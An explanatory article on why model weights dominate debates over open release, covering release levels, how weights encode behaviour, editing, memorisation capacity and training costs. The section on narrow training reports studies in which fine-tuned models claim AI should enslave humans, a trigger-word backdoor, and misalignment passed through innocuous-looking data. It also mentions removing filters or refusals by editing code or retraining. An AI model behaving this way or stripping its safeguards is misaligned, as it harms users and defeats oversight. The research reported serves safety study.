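# Why model weights are singled out in debates over releasing AI systems

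## The parts of an AI system and the claim about weights

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Which output it gives depends on a very large set of numbers. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on a great many examples and adjusts the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. The finished numbers are the model's weights. (Strictly, weights are only one kind of number that a model learns, but the debate over releasing models uses the word for all of them.)

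Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or an app. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about which models should have their weights published, but most of them, on both sides, treat publishing the weights as more important than publishing a model's code, its training data or a description of how it works.

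### What a developer can release

A developer can publish or withhold each part of a model separately. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts and what each lets a recipient do. (A foundation model is a large model with general abilities, which others can adapt to many tasks.) Its entry for trained weights begins "Alone, nothing", because weights are useless without the architecture, the design that specifies how many weights there are and in what order the calculations use them. Anyone with both can run the model using very little computing power. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. The architecture without the weights is much less useful, though it helps an engineer understand how to train a similar model.

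Inference code loads the finished weights and runs the model. A recipient can use it to get outputs immediately, and can also edit it. Developers often put filters against harmful requests in this code, and Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line removes the filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Training code produces the weights. Someone who has only the training code can study the method, but repeating the training from the beginning also requires the training data and enough computing power.

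Outsiders can search training data for bias and hate speech, and they need such data, among other things, to train their own model. Documentation contains the developer's account of the model's intended uses, test results and data sources, but it doesn't let anyone run the model. With hosted access, users send inputs through a website or programming interface and receive outputs, while the model, including its weights, stays on the provider's servers.

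Lists of an AI system's parts differ on where the weights belong. The OECD's *AI openness*, an article introducing a guide for governments, sorts the parts into code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) puts weights in a separate category, alongside datasets and code. It also distinguishes a model from a system. A public chatbot is a system, and its operator may add a user interface, content moderation and usage logs to the model. A download of the weights includes none of these additions.

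Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training or running a model more effective, fit none of these lists well because no developer can release or withhold them in a single decision. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these insights, unlike weights, generally do not exist as one digital object. They are spread across code, documents, messages and what staff remember, and staff can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

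### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries, arranges the ways of sharing a model on a seven-step scale. The table below follows the report's, except that the example in the last row comes from Seger and colleagues.

| Level of access | What a recipient can do | Example |
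|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Website or app only | Use the model through that one product | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to particular needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run the model on any suitable computer | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
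| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also download the data and the training code, within the limits of a licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, which covers the first four rows. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. Publishing code or data without the weights leaves a model closed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), likewise defines an open model as one whose weights are released, even if nothing else is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), also treats the release of weights alone as enough for an "open release". It comes from Z.AI, a Chinese developer of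 open-weight models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

Open-source AI is a stricter and disputed standard. It also asks for code, information about the training data, and freedom to use the model for any purpose. Many models called open-source do not meet it. For example, Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without training code, so Bengio and colleagues class them as open-weight. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), in *G7 Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*, proposed four labels to reduce the confusion. "Weights Available AI" includes the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" includes the same things under a licence without such restrictions. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and either the data or a full description of any data the developer cannot share. "Open Source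 AI with Open Data" requires all the data. All four labels require the weights to be released, though their requirements for code and data differ.

The terms have changed, which can mislead readers of older work. In 2023, Seger and colleagues used "open-source" for any model whose architecture and trained weights, at a minimum, were public, whatever the licence. Most people would now call such a model "open-weight".

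At the end of 2026, the strongest models available to the public are closed, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on December 3. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, was ahead. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored at a level a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was itself closed at first. Moonshot opened hosted access on October 23, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that day that the company had promised to release the weights by November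 4, which it did. For the twelve days before the release, the public could use the model only on terms set by Moonshot.

### The argument for singling out weights

The case for treating weights differently from everything else on the list comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. The weights determine what a model does.
2. They embody the costly part of making the model, yet they are cheap to copy.
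3. Whoever holds them can use and change the model without the developer, permanently.
4. Whatever else a holder needs is easier to obtain than the weights.
5. No other channel spreads a capability as fully.

Publishing the weights therefore matters most for the spread of capabilities, meaning growth in the number of people and organisations that can do what a given model can do.

The first premise, that weights determine a model's behaviour, is widely accepted. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, wrote in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights that weights determine the contents of a model's output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, explains that weights capture what a model has learned, and that this makes open-weight models "central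 to debates on openness in AI". NTIA also cautioned that weights are "not the only important component", since the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data affect performance too. That is true, but data and training procedure have their effect through the weights that training produces. The more serious difficulty is that a developer who published all its data and training code would also have published nearly everything that determines the model's behaviour, so the premise is not enough by itself to single out weights.

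Someone who receives an AI system's code and data still has to pay for the training, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who receives the weights gets the result of that spending as a file. The American research organisation RAND gives this as its first reason for concentrating on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect them from theft. It writes that weights "uniquely represent the culmination" of the computing power, data and improved methods that advanced training requires. Seger and colleagues judged in 2023 that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups had the computing resources to train a frontier model.

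Hosted access also spreads a capability without requiring users to train a model, but they remain dependent on the provider. The provider can watch how people use the model, limit them, cut them off, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Once someone has downloaded the weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), "each of these levers is lost with respect to that copy". Kapoor and colleagues base their distinction between open and closed models entirely on this loss of control, because many of the risks that people attribute to open models begin when the developer gives up exclusive control. They write that "open release of model weights is irreversible". NTIA lists three consequences of release: holders can customise the model beyond what the developer planned, the developer can no longer control or see what they do, and they can run the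 model on computers they choose. A developer can forbid some uses in a licence, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce, so they regard technical access to the weights as the more pressing matter.

According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only two other things to use it: computing power for inference, and the architecture, which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Inference code is not on that list, and Seger and colleagues explain that it is hardly an obstacle because other developers can easily write it, or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the original. Computing power is a larger obstacle than RAND's list suggests. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so at the frontier the danger of misuse lies mainly with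 well-resourced actors. This limits how far a release spreads a capability in practice, but it does not overturn the fourth premise, which requires only that the remaining needs be easier to meet than training a comparable model from scratch.

RAND's second reason for focusing on weights is that they are easier to guard than the other parts. They fill very large files, and most staff can do their work without reading them in full. An architecture is harder to protect because many colleagues need to know it and an engineer can memorize it, and much training data comes from public sources anyway. Some of the attention that weights receive may therefore reflect where control is feasible. Even if the first four premises are convincing, this reason is separate from the claim that weights matter most, because a part can be easy to guard without being the most important.

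The word "most" in the conclusion depends on the fifth premise, a comparison that the other four do not prove. Capabilities can also spread through hosted access, published techniques, rivals who train their own models, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If these channels bring a capability to nearly everyone within a few months, publishing the weights adds less than the first four premises suggest. Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA both call for this kind of comparison when assessing harm. They use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technology already pose. NTIA also includes models whose weights are already public in that baseline.

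People who accept the argument can still disagree about policy. Seger and colleagues see the danger in a capability spreading beyond its developer's control, and conclude that developers should not open some highly capable models, at least not at first. Kapoor and colleagues start from much the same account of what release does, but see that spread as a large part of the benefit. They stress the gains for competition, research and the distribution of power, and find the evidence on marginal risk too thin to settle most disputes about misuse.

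Basdevant and colleagues call for a discussion that "goes beyond a narrow focus on model weights". Their paper came out of a February 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University convened. They argue that safety depends on the whole system and the setting in which people use it, so examining the model alone will miss much of what causes or prevents harm. They are right that the same weights can sit behind a carefully moderated chatbot or on a private machine with no moderation. But whoever downloads the weights chooses between those two arrangements, which is a reason to pay attention to who can download them.

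## What model weights are and how they produce behaviour

The first premise of the argument, that the weights determine what a model does, is easiest to check on a model small enough to work out by hand. The smallest is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more learned number, the bias. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.1, the output is

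0.5 × 1 + (−0.25) × 2 + 0.1 = 0.1

Suppose a spam filter uses this neuron, and blocks an email if the output is above 0.5. This email gets through. If someone changes the second weight from −0.25 to 0.25, the same email produces

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.1

and the filter blocks it. The email, the threshold and the program are the same as before. Only one number is different.

### From a neuron to a language model

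A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Its formula is y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b is the list of biases, and y is the list of outputs. The function f is simple and fixed, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. If a second neuron with weights −1 and 1 and no bias joins the first, the layer turns the inputs 1 and 2 into the outputs 0.1 and 1.

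Engineers stack layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Stacking is useful because of the function f, without which two layers in a row would amount to a single layer with different numbers. The number of weights grows quickly with layer size, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million.

A language model consists mostly of such tables. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation for GPT-type models, and its outline still holds for most language models. For the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", the calculation runs as follows.

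1. The inference code splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table of weights, and adds information about the token's position.
3. An attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. Weights determine which earlier tokens count, and for how much.
4. A feed-forward step, which is two of the layers described above, transforms each vector separately and adds the result to it.
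5. The model repeats steps 3 and 4 dozens of times, with different weights each time.
6. A last table of weights turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Seattle" gets a high one.
7. The inference code picks a token, attaches it to the text, and starts again from the longer text.

The weights stay the same for every user and prompt, and the model does not use its training data while it runs, so whatever it learned in training has to be in the weights. The premise therefore holds in the sense that, once the architecture, inference code and input are fixed, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token. Step 7 usually involves a random draw based on these probabilities, so one prompt can lead to different answers.

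### How training sets the weights

Training adjusts the weights in small steps using a method called gradient descent, which also works on the single neuron. Suppose the email was spam, so the right output was 1, but the neuron gave 0.1. A common measure of the error is the squared difference, (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

Calculus gives the slope of this error for each number, meaning how fast the error changes as that number changes. The slopes are −1.8 for the first weight, −3.6 for the second and −1.8 for the bias. The second weight's slope is twice the first's because its input is twice as large. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the corresponding number. The weights become 0.59 and −0.07, and the bias becomes 0.19. The output for the same email is now 0.64, the error has fallen to 0.13, and the filter blocks the email.

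In a language model, the right output is the next token of a real text. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The computer works out a slope for every weight, adjusts all the weights slightly, and goes on to more text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from 2024 with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

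This first stage, pre-training, produces a predictor of text, which is not yet an assistant. A plausible continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be a list of further questions. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, quotes Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote in 2022 that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

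Developers close the gap with further training, mostly of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same measure of error as before. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually run several such stages, and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that deployed models often go through more fine-tuning for particular tasks.

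All of these stages change the weights, so a chatbot's politeness and its refusals of dangerous requests are stored in the same file as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Further training changes the weights again, so it can remove a model's refusals. A host may also add its own filters, which are separate from the weights.

### The size of the file

A finished model's weights are a long list of numbers, and the size of the file follows from a simple formula:

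size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes (GB), which fits on a memory stick. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka lists at 1.1 trillion weights, would take up 1.1 terabytes (TB) at 8 bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

The number of bits per weight is a choice. Morris and colleagues put their example of 8 billion weights at about 32 GB, or 32 bits each. Running a model also takes some memory beyond the size of the file. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) needed 17 GB to run Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, and 9 to 10 GB at 8 bits.

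### Base, fine-tuned, compressed and adapter weights

"The weights" of a model can mean several different files. Base weights come from pre-training alone. Further training produces fine-tuned weights, which are usually stored in a file of the same size with slightly different numbers in it. Most chatbots run on fine-tuned weights.

Quantization and pruning compress the weights of a finished model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a limited set of values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits). Pruning removes some of the weights. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Jaiswal and colleagues removed 30 to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. As NTIA points out, neither method needs new training data, so anyone who has the full weights can make a smaller version.

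Adapter weights are an add-on. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original table W as it is and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new table = W + s × BA

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and A and B are each 8 numbers wide, the adapter needs 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 new weights for that table, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, describe how people publish such files on model-sharing sites and load them when they run the model. An adapter is useless to anyone who lacks the base weights it was made for.

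Small adapters can clearly improve a model's performance. Subramanian and colleagues trained one on OLMo-1B, a small open model. The adapter had 2.1 million weights, 0.16% of the model's total, and raised accuracy on a set of school science questions from about 61% to 67%.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) kept all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fixed and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 55.2%.

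The method uses fixed random tables to expand thirteen numbers into a change to the model's large tables of weights. Thirteen numbers cannot hold much mathematics, so the change most likely brings out abilities that the model already had. The paper mentions that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. For the debate over release, this means that a tiny file can carry a useful improvement, but only to people who already have the model's full weights.

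### Deleting a few weights

If weights determine behaviour, changing them should change it. Researchers have tested this in several ways, the crudest of which is deleting weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and the model produced gibberish. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy was still 69.2%.

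They also traced why deleting one weight does so much damage. The weight sits in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large input and produces an enormous value. Later layers pass this value along unchanged, and it lowers the probability of common filler words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous value without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too.

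Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in 2026. They deleted the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published for five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they deleted the largest weights and found no measurable effect, so they concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. Their evidence does not establish this, because they chose the weights in the second group by size alone. Yu and colleagues had already found that the largest weights are often harmless, and they look instead for the spikes that a weight causes while the model runs. The five unaffected models may have critical weights that nobody has looked for with this method.

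Other recent work also finds that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, combine a weight's size with its slope in training to find the critical ones. Changing fewer than 0.5 in every million weights sharply degraded the models they tested. In a model with 8 billion weights, that would be fewer than 4,000. Some models divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal.

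Deleting weights can show that a model depends on them, but not what they store, because a model reduced to gibberish has lost all its abilities at once. Training only the critical weights is also not a convenient way to improve a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked super weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy dropped to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

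### Editing single facts

Editing is a more exact test, because the goal is to change one answer and leave the others alone. Meng and colleagues first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They ran it on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with the vectors for the subject (such as "Space Needle") scrambled. The probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the original vectors one at a time. In the middle of the model, the most effective single restoration was at the last token of the subject's name, and it recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect there.

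They then treated a feed-forward table W as a kind of lookup. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector that carries facts about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they calculated an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed W so that k would produce v. In its simplest form the change is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v. Edits of this kind, to a single layer, succeeded 99.8% of the time on a standard test.

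The formula also explains why an edit can affect other facts: any other subject whose vector partly overlaps with k gets part of the change. One edit may do little harm, but the harm from thousands of edits adds up. A newer method, AlphaEdit, is designed to prevent this by limiting the change to directions that don't overlap with the vectors for a sample of other facts.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested the method on Llama 3 8B with 2,000 false facts. Before editing, the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one in 7.8% of cases. After editing, it did so in 99.3% of cases, and in 93.4% when they rephrased the prompt. But accuracy on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. After 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to 49%. The method also largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, two models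 with a different internal design.

Even these success rates overstate how well editing works, because they only compare the probabilities of two answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked edited models questions in the ordinary way and let them write out their answers. Success averaged 38.5% across six methods, ranging from 1.2% to 61.1%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token as it answered, and had cut off its output at the correct length. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success was about 10%.

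The successful edits matter more to the premise than the failures, because they show that someone can change what a model treats as true by changing numbers in one table, without touching its code or giving it any new text. The failures show that facts share weights, so nobody can correct one entry as they would in a database.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Behaviour is mixed together in the weights in the same way. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains a security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of cases. But on a set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were also "misaligned", such as claims that AI should enslave humans, or harmful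 advice. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

The researchers ran several comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough, and the researchers suspect that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to express. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it does not depend on the training that turns a predictor into an assistant. The researchers still regard much of the mechanism as unexplained.

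Other data and models give similar results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though a person checking them would have seen only harmless numbers.

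Someone who has the weights can run the model and see how it behaves, while someone who has only the training data may have to train a model to find out what effect the data has. This is relevant to the earlier objection that training data and training code also determine behaviour.

Researchers are starting to predict how far such changes spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes training models to take on a persona, such as an unsafe or flattering one, in one subject area and then measuring how often it appears in others. The rates inside and outside the trained area often follow a regular relationship. The spread also depends on which weights the training changes. When the researchers trained only three neighbouring layers at a time, an unsafe persona spread less if those layers were later in the model, in all ten pairs of subject areas they tested. According to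 *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, an earlier round of training can also make the effects of a later round spread more widely.

### How much a weight can store

Another way to study what is in the weights is to measure how much information they can hold. Ordinary text is unsuitable for this because a model that knows the language can predict a sentence well without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2025 study by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. If a trained model predicts one of these sequences better than chance, it must have stored information about that sequence.

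In the version that Tan and colleagues use, each sequence has 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Picking one item out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model's predictions allow the sequence to be written in 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504. Researchers keep adding sequences until the total number of stored bits stops growing, then divide that total by the number of weights. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored sequences that were not in the training data and found that the model had stored almost nothing about them.

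| Source | What the models stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (2025) | Random sequences, models trained from scratch | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, all weights fine-tuned | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, LoRA adapters | 2 to 3.4 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work as suggesting 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower figure coming from a study of made-up facts. The outlier in the table, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), had models memorise random labels instead of random sequences. The result depends on the set-up, so no single figure applies in general. Most of these measurements also come from models far smaller than those whose release is debated.

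At roughly 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 GB. The 15 trillion tokens that Morris and colleagues mention take up about 7 TB, nearly two thousand times as much, so the weights can't be a copy of the training data. They can contain some passages word for word, but most of what they keep has to be more general. Storing each weight more precisely adds little capacity. In the 2025 study, going from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

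What a model stores also depends on how it was trained. Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit numbers in the training data for an arithmetic task. The model stored 92% of the secret information when trained with supervised fine-tuning. It stored none with reinforcement learning, because it almost never came up with the secrets and so was never rewarded for them. People who publish weights, even a small adapter, may therefore also publish some of their private data, especially after supervised training.

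### What the numbers need around them

The premise has two limits. One is that the weights must be used with the architecture, as the neuron at the start of this section illustrates. Its three numbers were 0.5, −0.25 and 0.1, but a list of them doesn't indicate which is the bias. If a program takes 0.5 as the bias and the other two as the weights, the same inputs give −0.25 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0.1. The architecture specifies how each number in the file is used.

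The inference code, which uses the weights to generate text, has to be right as well. Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama 3 8B and another model, GPT-J, produced incoherent text even before any editing. The likely cause was a fault in the inference code, which mishandled prompts of different lengths. When they switched to a standard program, the problem seemed to go away for the unedited models, which suggests that the weights were not at fault.

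The other limit is that the same weights can produce different behaviour in different circumstances. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often when they asked it to reply in a format that resembled code. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the prompt, so that it seemed normal otherwise.

Software around the model can change its behaviour too. *Activation Steering* reports that adding a vector associated with honesty to the Llama model's internal calculations as it ran cut its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, without changing any weights. Tools also affect what a model does. A model can only output text or other data, but a program can treat that output as a search query or a command and feed back the result. Because the surrounding software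 affects behaviour, test scores vary with the set-up.

The weights fix how a model responds to each possible input, while the prompt and the surrounding software determine which inputs it gets and what happens to its outputs. Nobody can list everything a set of weights will do, because that would require trying every prompt with every tool.

A model's weights file contains billions of unlabelled numbers, such as 0.59 and −0.07. Researchers can trace some facts to particular layers and find a few weights that a model can't do without, but they cannot yet determine from the file what the model knows or how it will act. People can copy and run the model without knowing this. Developers and downloaders both have to find out what a model can do mainly by testing it, and anyone who downloads the model also gets whatever the tests missed.

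## What it costs to make each part and to copy it

The second premise is that producing the weights is the expensive part of making a model, while copying them is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone without a copy could produce equivalent weights, but would need the same kinds of compute, data and algorithmic improvements. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a copied model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

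The case for singling out weights has to rest on two claims together, that they cost a lot to recreate and that a recipient can use them almost at once. Cheap copying alone doesn't set weights apart, because code and data are files too, and a high production cost isn't enough either, because some training data is also very expensive. Both claims can be checked for the weights and for every other part.

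### Training, fine-tuning and copying one model

Few developers publish enough to work out what a model cost. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is an exception. It has released the weights, data, code and training logs of its Olmo 3 language models. The largest has 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so its costs are at the low end.

The usual unit of cost is the GPU-hour, meaning one AI chip (a GPU) running for one hour. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that each of their chips, Nvidia H100s, processed 1,960 tokens per second while training the 32-billion-weight model. The main stage of training covered 5.5 trillion tokens, so at full speed it would take

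5.5 trillion ÷ 1,960 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 780,000 GPU-hours

Crashes and other engineering problems raised the computing time for the early training of Olmo 3 to about 980,000 GPU-hours. Including the later stages and the testing between them, the team needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips to produce Olmo 3 Think, a version that reasons step by step before answering. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

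*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a breakdown by stage, so training can be compared with fine-tuning. The dollar figures below again assume $2 per GPU-hour, and the file size assumes 16 bits per weight.

| Step, for the model with 32 billion weights | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the base that all versions share | 1,120,912 | $2.2 million |
| Turn the base into Olmo 3 Think | 96,561 | $193,000 |
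| Turn the base into Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly | 7,128 | $14,000 |
| Copy the finished file (64 GB) | none | about nine minutes on a 1 Gbit/s line |

Making the Instruct version took 0.6% as much chip time as making the base model. Larger models take longer to copy, but not by enough to matter. Amazon's Ergo is 1.1 TB, or 8,800 gigabits, so a one-gigabit-per-second line transfers it in about two and a half hours.

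The Instruct figure slightly understates the resources needed for fine-tuning because it leaves out the many settings the team tried before the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that such experiments used more than 91% of the compute in every stage after the base model. An outsider who follows the published recipe can skip most of them, but one who wants something new from the model will have to run some.

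Adapting an existing model can take far less computing than training one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists what it took to train several models. The developers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B started from a Llama model with 70 billion weights and trained it on another 200 billion tokens and on millions of examples in English and South-East Asian languages. This took about 76,000 GPU-hours. Training Apertus-70B, a model of the same size, from scratch took about 6 million. Starting from existing weights took little more than 1% as much chip time, although the two projects had different aims and used slightly different chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the whole training pipeline took about 250,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Fine-tuning and the other final stages took about 4,000 of those hours.

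### What headline costs leave out

The best-known cost figure for an open-weight model is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Like the $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3, it covers chip time for the training that produced the released model and leaves out most of the work the developer had to do beforehand.

Morrison and colleagues counted the compute used to develop the Olmo 3 family of models. The final training runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours in total. Experiments, tests of different settings and failed runs took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the combined total, so counting only the final runs would understate the compute by a factor of more than five. The team also used 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip to generate synthetic data, which is text written by other models for use in training.

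At companies, too, final training runs account for a minority of spending on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total spending on this compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.AI and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. The estimates have wide margins of error because the companies don't publish the compute behind every model, but all three are well below half. An earlier example is BLOOM, an open model from 2022, whose final run used only 37% of the project's energy, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

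Staff are a further cost. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections. Compute for research and training accounted for $4.1 billion and running models for customers for $2.7 billion, which leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Arcee, a smaller developer, reported spending $20 million on its four Trinity models over six months, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist. This figure is unusually complete because it includes compute, salaries, data, storage and operations.

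Someone who copies the weights avoids all of these costs. The full cost may overstate what the copy is worth, though, because a rival building an equivalent model would not have to repeat every failed experiment. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.AI's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Epoch AI is sceptical about how much followers save, because both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Replacing a set of weights therefore probably costs more than the final run but less than the original developer spent in total.

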